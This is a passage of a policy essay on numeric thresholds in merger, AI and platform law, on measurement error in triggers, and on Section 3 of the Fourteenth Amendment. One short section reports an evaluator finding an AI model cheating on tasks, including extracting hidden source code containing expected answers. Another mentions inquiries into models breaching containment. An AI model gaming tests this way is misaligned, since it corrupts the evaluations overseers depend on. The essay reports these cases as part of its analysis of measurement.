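The settlement required no sale of a studio or channel before closing, so the HHI rose by as much as the states had predicted. The settlement instead regulates the merged company's behaviour, a kind of remedy that the FTC disfavours, according to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*. It is unclear whether the promises will protect cinemas and cable customers. The film quotas address the states' fear that the merged company would release fewer films, as Disney did after buying 20th Century Fox, but they last only five years.

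Because the case settled, Paramount never had to rebut the presumption at trial. Critics asked the judge to reject the settlement as too weak, but she concluded that their objections did "not rise to the level of legal violations" (Boston 25 News, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). She asked whether the terms were fair, reasonable and lawful, a much easier test to meet than rebutting the presumption would have been. To make a presumption bind enforcers as well as companies, legislators could require any settlement to bring the indicator back below the threshold, or require the judge to find that other evidence rebuts the presumption.

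## Numeric thresholds in AI and platform law

American merger law presumes harm only when companies combine, but two European laws apply a similar presumption to companies that grow on their own. Some American states use numeric thresholds to decide which AI developers have legal duties.

| Law | Threshold | Degree of binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Rebuttable presumption |
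| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus user numbers | Rebuttable presumption |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ training operations, plus revenue of $500 million for most duties | Automatic without override |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ training operations | Automatic, until a president revoked it |

### The AI Act's presumption

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

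training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

The procedure is in *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's edition:

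1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue in the notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission assesses the argument and must reject it if the provider has not proved its case.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's extra duties apply from the time its model passes the threshold, even if the provider contests them, and end only if the Commission tells the provider that its challenge has succeeded. The provider also bears the burden of persuasion, which in an American merger case stays with the government.

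The classification gives the provider extra duties to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Any harsher measure needs a separate decision. The Commission may, for example, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

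The Commission also has discretion to designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the model's parameters, data, training computation, capabilities and number of users. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no such review for models above the threshold, whose total training computation can only increase.

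### Who updates the number?

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission still decides when a change is necessary.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.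 The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026, after legislators had amended other parts of the Act. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

As training gets cheaper, an unchanged threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold can also miss a capable model that needed little computation, and correcting that error depends on the designation route. The Commission had put off further rules on the criteria for that route, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

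### Enforcement up to late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received the first set, including OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). For the copyright requests, Virkkunen mentioned about 20 companies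 and Mondaq more than 30.

That autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time their models had breached containment. The scientific panel, whose members had taken office only in June, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Such incidents may fall outside the Act. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before release. The Commission interprets it somewhat more broadly in its FAQ, counting internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. Even so, a developer that kept its best model for its own research might never have these duties for that model, however far ahead it put the company.

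### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and users, and has an "entrenched and durable position" or will foreseeably have one soon. The law presumes each of these from numbers:

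- *Impact:* turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states.
- *Gateway:* at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- *Entrenchment:* user numbers above those levels in each of the last three years.

A company that meets all three tests has two months to notify the Commission, which then normally has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that its service is exceptional. If the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation; otherwise, the Commission can reject it at once. Within six months of designation, a gatekeeper must comply with a list of rules, including a ban on ranking its own products above rivals' in search results.

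ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried and failed to rebut the presumption. It argued that its market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies such as Meta. The Commission designated it in September 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. The court reasoned that ByteDance's worldwide value showed it had the money to exploit TikTok's large European audience. TikTok had also reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, so it was no longer just a challenger.

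X, formerly Twitter, also met the thresholds, but its rebuttal succeeded. After a five-month investigation, the Commission concluded in October 2024 that X was not an important gateway for businesses to reach users. X showed that it did not meet one of the three underlying conditions, whereas ByteDance had mostly disputed what its size meant. A developer at 41% could likewise argue that its customers can easily leave, but an argument that it earns most of its money elsewhere would fail.

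The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds. It did this in April 2024 with Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission expected the number of end users to rise. In November 2025 it opened similar investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which met the thresholds, and aimed to finish both within twelve months. The cloud cases matter for AI because developers rent much of their computing power from such companies, and the number of monthly users is a poor measure of that dependence.

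### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, along with the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These were interim figures that the Commerce Department could replace. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which did not require a vote in Congress, and the reporting duty lapsed with it.

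California put the same figure into a statute. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

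New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, after amendments that brought the two laws close together. The version the legislature first passed banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

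California and New York have chosen the most binding design on the five-degree scale. A developer above both thresholds has the duties automatically, with no hearing to argue that its model is harmless and no official who can excuse it. Legislators could accept this partly because publishing a safety plan costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

### Is training compute a good proxy?

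Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a strong case for using compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more computation generally produces more capable models, and that a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The total is also fairly easy to verify and hard to reduce without making the model worse. They want regulators to use the threshold only to choose which models to examine, and to base any required precautions on tests of the model itself.

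Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between computation and risk changes too much for a fixed threshold. Small models regularly outperform older ones many times their size. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, which adds little or nothing to the training total. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in where thresholds are set, but later events support her argument. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the formula above. That is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

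This evidence weakens the case for some laws more than others. Under the AI Act, the Commission can correct a miss by designating an efficient model that falls below the threshold, but SB 53 has no such provision. Heim and Koessler's first filter therefore works best when officials also have some discretion.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed numbers with thresholds that move with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold is also better for identifying concentrated power, because power depends on how far one developer is ahead of the rest. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute can't distinguish between the leading developers if they all pass it.

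Before SB 53 passed, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the policy's purpose. It groups possible thresholds by whether they measure properties of the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's capabilities or its effects in use. The experts considered compute the most attractive measure of cost but thought it usually worked best combined with other measures. They were sceptical of general thresholds for company size, and they advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold's value.

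SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which spares universities and small companies, but a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

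### What the numbers leave out

The thresholds use training operations as a proxy for a model's capability, turnover and market value for a company's size, and user numbers for its reach. None of them measures control over a state or a society. When the Commission cleared X, its owner, Elon Musk, was campaigning for Donald Trump, in whose administration he later worked. The Commission was assessing whether businesses needed X to reach customers, so the platform's political influence was not relevant.

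The Digital Markets Act comes closest, since it treats three years of high user numbers as evidence of entrenchment, though only in a market. Three years may be far too long to wait if AI lets a company or government secure its position quickly. The Act is also the only one of these laws whose thresholds lead directly to broad limits on how a company treats its rivals and customers. A gatekeeper can still keep growing, and the Commission can break it up or temporarily ban it from acquisitions only after repeated violations and a further investigation.

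These rules largely don't cover governments. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a would-be autocrat's security service could escape it altogether. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and a bloodless seizure of power could happen without any of them.

The developer's rise from 28% to 41% of computing power would add no new duty under these laws, because a developer of that size passes the AI thresholds long before its share reaches 28%. By Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have performed 10²⁵ operations in about four hours and 10²⁶ in less than two days if it had used all its chips for one training run at about 40% of their top speed.

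## Measurement error and revised data

A developer can calculate its own training operations fairly exactly, but a monitor can only estimate the developer's share of all computing power. The 41% in the hypothetical case could therefore mislead officials, in four ways that call for different remedies:

- *Revision.* The monitor publishes 41% and corrects it to 38% two quarters later, when better data on chip sales arrive.
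- *An uncertain trend.* Some indicators measure the distance from a long-term trend, and nobody can be sure where the trend stands today until several more years of data exist.
- *A poor proxy.* The 41% is correct, but a share of chips is a poor guide to the developer's power.
- *Gaming.* The developer keeps the number below 40% without becoming any less powerful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control.

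### Interest rates set from first estimates

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. With inflation at 3% and output 1% below that level, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 5%. The formula matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, but Taylor used figures that nobody had when the Fed made those decisions.

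Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, showed that the Taylor rule recommends considerably different interest rates when it uses the data officials had at the time instead of revised data. In a 1997 draft with the same title, Orphanides reconstructed the original data from the forecasts that Fed staff prepared for policy meetings. The difference between the rate recommended in real time and the rate recommended with 1994 data had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and it reached nearly 2 points in the worst quarter. Quarterly changes in the Fed's actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so the error in the recommendation was about as large as the Fed's typical rate change.

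Much of the error came from the output gap. Fed staff estimated it at −1.25% on average, compared with −0.23% in the 1994 data, and that difference alone raises the recommended rate by half a point. Waiting a few months would not have solved the problem, because the recommendation for a given quarter moved by as much as 1.7 points over the following year.

Revised data can also lead observers to blame officials for the wrong mistake. Some observers said the Fed kept its rate below the one given by Taylor's formula in 1992 because of strains in the financial system, but with the data available at the time, the Fed's rate was above the formula's. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, similarly disputes the view that the Fed caused the high inflation of the 1970s by reacting too weakly to expected inflation. In his estimates from real-time data,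 the Fed reacted strongly.

Anyone who drafts a trigger therefore has to specify which version of the number counts. If the first version counts and the monitor later corrects 41% to 38%, the developer has spent two quarters under a freeze it should not have faced. If only the final version counts, a developer that is actually at 41% can keep buying chips during the two quarters before that version is ready.

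### A trend that moves afterwards

Estimates of the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares credit with its long-term trend, change as new data arrive, and better data collection cannot fix this. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated the American gap from 1980 to 2010 as officials would have seen it each quarter, then recalculated it with all the data up to the end of 2010. Statisticians had revised the credit and GDP figures only slightly, but each new year of data changed the estimate of the past trend, and so changed the gap.

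The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated the trend in several ways. With most of these methods, the typical revision was between 75% and 150% of the typical gap, and the real-time and final gaps had opposite signs in 25% to 40% of quarters. The slow-moving trend that the Basel Committee chose did somewhat better than most.

They also tested the gap as an alarm that goes off when it is in the top tenth of its historical range. Whichever trend they used, at most 40% of the real-time alarms also appeared in the final data. False alarms were a bigger problem than missed booms for most methods, including the Basel Committee's. Several methods gave false alarms between 2001 and 2003, when the economy was recovering from a recession. Raising capital requirements in late 2001 would have left American banks $2 billion to $59 billion short of capital, depending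 on the size of the increase and how much spare capital the banks wanted to keep.

An early estimate can give a useful warning even if it differs from the final value. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the credit-to-GDP gap can predict banking crises in real time. It can do so even when the early estimate is a poor measure of how far credit was above its trend. People who set a threshold should therefore test it on the figures as first published, because those figures will trigger the response.

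The 41% figure avoids this problem because a share of computing power doesn't depend on a trend, but a threshold for "unusually fast growth" in a developer's computing power would be affected by it.

### A recession signal without a recession

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, proposed an indicator that could start payments to households automatically at the beginning of a recession. It gives a signal when

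average unemployment rate over three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

*The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that the rule's signal came by the fourth month of all nine American recessions since 1960. It also came in November 1976, when there was no recession. In July 2024 the reading reached 0.53.

That day Sahm herself said she was not concerned that a recession was under way (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The economy had just grown at an annual rate of 2.8%. The Sahm rule reading fell to 0.43 in October and 0.27 the following February (FRED, *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*), and in April 2025 Sahm confirmed that "there was not a recession" (Krugman 2025, *An Interview With Claudia Sahm*).

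The false alarm in 2024 came from a flaw in the proxy, not from data revisions. Sahm notes in *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* that the unemployment rate does not change after publication, apart from a yearly update to its seasonal adjustment. Unemployment rises when people lose their jobs, but also when more people start looking for work. The economics blog Econbrowser (2024) found that in 2001 and 2008 the indicator passed its threshold mostly because the number of unemployed people had risen, not because the labour force had grown. In the year before the 2024 signal, about a third of the increase in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force.

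The margin was also tiny. Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule* cites a calculation by the blogger Mike Shedlock, who used unemployment rates with more decimal places and got 0.49. If Congress had adopted Sahm's proposal, rounding would have determined whether the Treasury sent payments to millions of households in a growing economy. Those payments would have been wasteful but not disastrous, which is one reason the indicator is suited to triggering them.

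### The dismissal of a statistician

The monthly report that contains the unemployment rate also includes an estimate of how many jobs employers have added, which statisticians revise heavily. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, alleging that the figures were manipulated for political reasons (Rugaber, 2025, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*).

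There was no evidence of manipulation. The revisions were large by historical standards, but the bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey (CBS News, *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*). The White House withdrew its first choice of successor after criticism of his qualifications. A year after the dismissal, the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from the bureau, 51 to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

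This is evidence of pressure on the people who produce a number, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone later falsified a figure. But McEntarfer lost her job over a number that triggered no automatic response. The head of a body monitoring AI developers would face more pressure if her next report could freeze a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She might delay an honest correction because it would look like an admission of error or bias, which would leave the published figure wrong for longer.

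Pressure can also come through the budget, since someone who dislikes a statistic can make it less reliable by cutting the funds for collecting it, without altering the figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut back its data collection in 2025 for lack of resources, and about a third of its leadership posts were empty when Trump nominated Matsumoto, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto To Head Agency*.

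### Staying below the line

A threshold is supposed to change behaviour, so not every response to it is gaming. Edge and Meisenzahl found that most American bank assets in 2001 and 2003 belonged to banks whose capital was just above 10% of risk-weighted assets, the level at which regulators classed a bank as well capitalised. Those banks held as much capital as regulators wanted. A developer that stops buying chips at 39% has likewise done what the threshold was meant to encourage.

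The developer would be gaming the measure if it asked a partner to buy the next 100,000 chips and run the developer's models on them. The developer's measured share would stay at 39% while its power grew. The monitor could count the partner's chips too, but officials would then have to separate evasion from ordinary business, as with the computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

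Measures of AI capability have a stranger version of this problem, because the system being tested can exploit the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

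| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

If a law set a threshold at a 40-hour working week, the model would be below it in the first row and above it in the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on judgment, concluding from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR's estimates were already imprecise before cheating became such a problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

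OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a trigger relied on such an estimate, the evaluator would need to be able to publish without the developer's permission.

### What a reading of 41% can justify

Published estimates of computing power are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world total at 10% to 15%, a range of about a fifth either side of the midpoint. The same relative error on a figure of 41% would be about 8 points in each direction, so a margin of 5 points is fairly optimistic.

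Suppose the measured share is within 5 points of the true share 95% of the time, and errors follow a bell curve. If officials had no other reason to think one value near 40% more likely than another, a reading of 41% would mean there is about a 65% chance that the developer's true share is above 40%. They would need a reading of about 44% to be 95% sure.

The rise from 28% is much more certain. Even if both readings have independent errors of this size, the developer's share has grown by between 6 and 20 points. Officials can therefore be confident that the developer is large and has grown quickly, but not that its share has crossed the 40% threshold. This is enough to justify demanding its purchase and rental records, which would also narrow the margin of error, but it is a weak basis for a freeze that applies only above 40%.

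These calculations cover only random error. If the monitor wrongly leaves out computing power that a partner runs for the developer, every reading will be too low, and the stated margin will not account for the shortfall.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even with an exact share, we would not know how likely it is that the developer is becoming dangerous, which is the more important question. That likelihood depends on how common the danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is on its way to entrenched power in 5% of quarters, and that the indicator gives a signal in 80% of those quarters and a false alarm in 10% of the others.

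Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 are dangerous and produce 40 signals. The other 950 are safe and produce 95 signals. The chance that a signal means real danger is therefore

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Safe quarters greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so most signals are false even though the indicator is right far more often than it is wrong. A signal still raises the probability of danger from 5% to 30%, and without one the probability falls to about 1%.

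The result is sensitive to the assumption that danger is present in 5% of quarters. If the share is 1%, only about 7% of signals are real, and if it is 20%, two thirds are. According to QuantSeeker's *Recessions and Market Timing*, about 8% of months since 1985 were in recession. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI-enabled entrenchment.

A 30% chance is well under the 50% at which an automatic freeze starts to do better than the reluctant official in the earlier example. In that example, a needless freeze caused a loss of 10 and a justified one prevented a loss of 20. Freezing after all 135 signals would prevent losses of 40 × 20 = 800 but cause losses of 95 × 10 = 950, which is worse than doing nothing. A 30% chance can still justify a smaller step.

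Now suppose that officials respond to each signal by inspecting the developer and requiring monthly reports for three months. Suppose also that this prevents only a quarter of the harm when the danger is real, a saving of 5, and causes a loss of 1 when it is not. In total, it prevents losses of 200 and causes losses of 95. Officials can also drop the monthly reports as soon as an inspection finds nothing, whereas a developer that has had to sell its data centres will not get them back.

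Acting on a signal that is right 30% of the time is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about 2.4 times the harm it does in a false one. People who think a seizure of power would be irreversible will say that even a freeze easily passes this test. They may be right about a short freeze. A forced sale or a government takeover is harder to defend, because in seven cases out of ten officials would do permanent damage, and possibly concentrate power themselves, when there was no threat to prevent.

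### Remedies and their delays

*Averaging* several readings reduces random error. Sahm uses a three-month average because, as she told Krugman, "we never want to overreact to one month of data". Averaging four quarterly readings with independent errors would halve a 5-point margin to 2.5. But averaging also delays detection of a real rise. If the developer's share rises by 4 points a quarter from 29% to 49%, its four-quarter average does not pass 40% until the share reaches 49%, two quarters after a single reading passes it at 41%. Nor does averaging reduce an error that is the same in every reading, such as the one that results when the monitor never counts a partner's chips.

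*Using several indicators* can reduce either false alarms or missed dangers, depending on how officials combine them. The table assumes two indicators that are each as reliable as the one above and have independent errors.

| Signal required from | Dangerous quarters detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 40 of 50 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two | 48 of 50 | about 180 | 21% |
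| Both of two | 32 of 50 | about 10 | 77% |

A rule that triggers when either indicator crosses its threshold suits an inspection, and one that requires both suits a freeze. Requiring both means waiting for the slower indicator, which may never cross. In August 2025 a version of the Sahm rule based on unemployment among young and black Americans crossed the recession threshold, while the standard version was still below it in December (Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America's labour market*). The modified version had signalled recent recessions a month or two earlier than the standard one. In practice, errors are rarely independent, and two indicators built from the same estimates of chip sales will tend to be wrong together.

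*Separate entry and exit thresholds* stop a response from switching on and off with every small error, but they don't prevent a false first alarm, and they make its consequences last longer. A developer whose true share stays at 39%, measured with a 5-point margin of error, has about a one in three chance each quarter of a reading above 40%. If the response ends only when a reading falls below 35%, the chance of release is about 6% a quarter, so the average wait is more than four years. A freeze would end sooner because rivals would keep growing, but a reporting duty, which leaves the developer's share unchanged, could last that long. Drafters could shorten the wait by letting the duty lapse after a year unless a new reading confirmed it. Sahm gave a related warning that politics tends to overwhelm the decision to withdraw economic support during a recovery.

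*Confirmation by a second source* gives the same improvement as requiring two indicators, provided the source is independent. An inspector who counts the chips in the developer's data centres would be independent, but a second analyst who reads the same company announcements would not. Waiting for confirmation can cause a long delay. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, did not announce until December 1992 that a recession had ended in March 1991.

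With the numbers above, a freeze that waits for confirmation prevents losses of 32 × 20 = 640 and causes losses of about 95, so it is now much better than doing nothing. The freeze prevents less if the developer becomes harder to stop while officials wait, but it remains worthwhile unless the delay removes about 85% of its benefit. That could happen if a developer needed only a few months to put itself beyond the regulator's reach.

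## Who decides that a trigger has been met: Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment

Somebody has to declare that a threshold has been met, however good the data are. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution sets a severe consequence in advance and makes it hard to lift, but does not specify who decides when it applies.

Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866, after the Civil War, and intended Section 3 to keep former Confederates from returning to power. The clause bars people from almost any state or federal office if they once swore, as officials or legislators, to support the Constitution and then "engaged in insurrection or rebellion" against it or helped its enemies. The bar lasts until two-thirds of each house of Congress vote to remove it. Although the oath is easy to verify, people can find it very hard to agree on whether someone engaged in insurrection.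 The clause does not define the word or mention a tribunal.

### Three senses of "automatic"

Lawyers argue about whether Section 3 is "self-executing", or automatic. This can mean three different things:

- *It needs no statute.* The clause has legal force even if Congress never passes a law to enforce it.
- *It needs no court.* The bar applies to a person before any judge has ruled.
- *It needs no official to act.* The person leaves office, or stays off the ballot, without anyone doing anything.

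Every clause needs someone to enforce it unless the person it covers complies voluntarily. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) that Senator Lyman Trumbull complained less than a year after ratification that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of Section 3. Congress then passed the Enforcement Act of 1870, which let federal attorneys sue to remove them.

The Constitution also requires a president to be at least 35. An election official can apply that rule by checking a birth certificate, without a statute or a trial. Supporters of a self-executing Section 3 say that it works the same way in law, but people rarely disagree about a candidate's age.

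Good records do not always prevent a dispute. A president must also be a natural-born citizen, and opponents of Barack Obama spent years claiming in court that he was ineligible, even though he had a birth certificate from Hawaii. The age rule is easy to apply partly because nobody has had much to gain from contesting it.

### Does Section 3 need a statute?

The main authority for saying that it does is Griffin's Case of 1869. A prisoner in Virginia argued that his conviction was void because his trial judge had sat in the state's legislature during the war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who heard the case as a circuit judge, rejected this. Ticktin and Sasson (2023), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, quote his reasoning at length:

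1. Section 3 excludes a class of people without naming them.
2. Before it can operate, somebody has to establish who belongs to the class, which takes proceedings, evidence, decisions and enforcement.
3. Only Congress can provide these, because Section 5 of the amendment gives Congress the power to enforce it "by appropriate legislation".

Chase also feared the consequences of immediately disqualifying everyone in the South who had joined the rebellion, according to Dorf on Law's *Of Insurrections, Presidents, and the Utter Failure of Constitutional Law* (2023). If every disqualified judge had lost his authority the moment the states ratified the amendment, prisoners could have challenged a great many convictions.

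The first two steps are hard to deny, but the third is weaker. Courts routinely establish disputed facts under their ordinary procedures, and giving Congress enforcement power does not obviously take it from everyone else. The precedent is also weak. Dorf on Law's *What it means to say that Section 3 of the 14th Amendment* (2023) points out that Chase was not speaking for the full Supreme Court and had earlier taken the opposite view. In the treason case against Jefferson Davis, the former Confederate president, he had held that Section 3 was self-executing and was the only punishment for Confederate traitors, which would have spared Davis a trial. Chase may have had his own reasons to avoid a trial. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Salmon Portland Chase, Case of Davis* notes that some people speculated he feared a conviction would damage his chances of running for president.

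The law professor Kurt Lash makes a more cautious case against automatic effect. His abstract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy lists whether Section 3 needs enabling legislation among several questions that the section does not expressly answer. In *The Meaning and Ambiguity of Section Three of the Fourteenth Amendment*, Lash (2024) accepts that the clause kept leading rebels out of Congress, state office and federal appointments when Congress enforced it under Section 5. He finds the history unclear and the text ambiguous on anything beyond that. His argument puts the burden of proof on those who say Section 3 needs no statute, though it doesn't prove that one is required.

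William Baude and Michael Stokes Paulsen, also law professors, accept that burden in *The Sweep and Force of Section Three* (2024). They argue from the wording that "No person shall" hold office is a command, like the age rule, and that the only task Section 3 itself gives Congress is to lift the bar. They conclude that disqualification is immediate and that every state or federal official whose job includes judging qualifications should apply it. In *The Use and Misuse of Section Three's "Legislative History"*, they reply to Lash that drafting history is second-best evidence of what a text means, and that he misdescribes some of it.

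Baude and Paulsen's argument that Section 3 needs no statute is stronger than Chase's argument that it does, because his third step doesn't follow from the other two. But their answer leaves many different officials to decide the facts, and those officials may disagree about the same person.

### A county commissioner in New Mexico

The clause was rarely used after 1872, when Congress granted amnesty to most former Confederates. It was used again after 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat.

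Couy Griffin, an elected commissioner of Otero County in New Mexico, was in that crowd. He had also toured the country in the preceding days urging people to come to Washington, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Judgment*. In March 2022 three residents of the state sued to remove him. They could do so because New Mexico lets any private citizen challenge an official's right to hold office. CREW's *The Couy Griffin Case*, by the advocacy group that helped bring the lawsuit, describes how the judge decided. He defined an insurrection as

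- a gathering of people
- acting to prevent the execution of federal law
- for a public purpose
- through violence, force or intimidation by numbers.

The judge found that the attack on the Capitol met this definition and that Griffin had engaged in it. Griffin did not need to have been violent himself or convicted of insurrection to be disqualified. On 6 September 2022 he ordered Griffin's immediate removal, as WGBH's *A New Mexico judge cites insurrection in barring a county commissioner* (2022) reported. No court had removed an official under Section 3 since 1869.

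The judge also ruled that Griffin had been ineligible since 6 January 2021, yet he had stayed in office for another twenty months, until less than four months of his term remained. The same gap between legal effect and enforcement could arise with a freeze on a developer's chip purchases. If the freeze legally begins when the developer crosses 40% but nobody declares the crossing until two quarters later, lawyers will argue about every purchase made in between.

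Griffin's case was also a weak test of the procedure. He represented himself at trial and called no witnesses, and the New Mexico Supreme Court dismissed his appeal because his lawyer had failed to file a required document.

### Colorado and Trump v. Anderson

In September 2023 six Colorado voters asked a state court to keep Trump off the ballot for the state's Republican presidential primary. After a five-day trial, the judge found that he had engaged in insurrection but let him stay on the ballot because she did not think Section 3 covered the presidency. In December the state's supreme court reversed her decision, four to three, and ordered him excluded, but it put the order on hold so that the US Supreme Court could review it.

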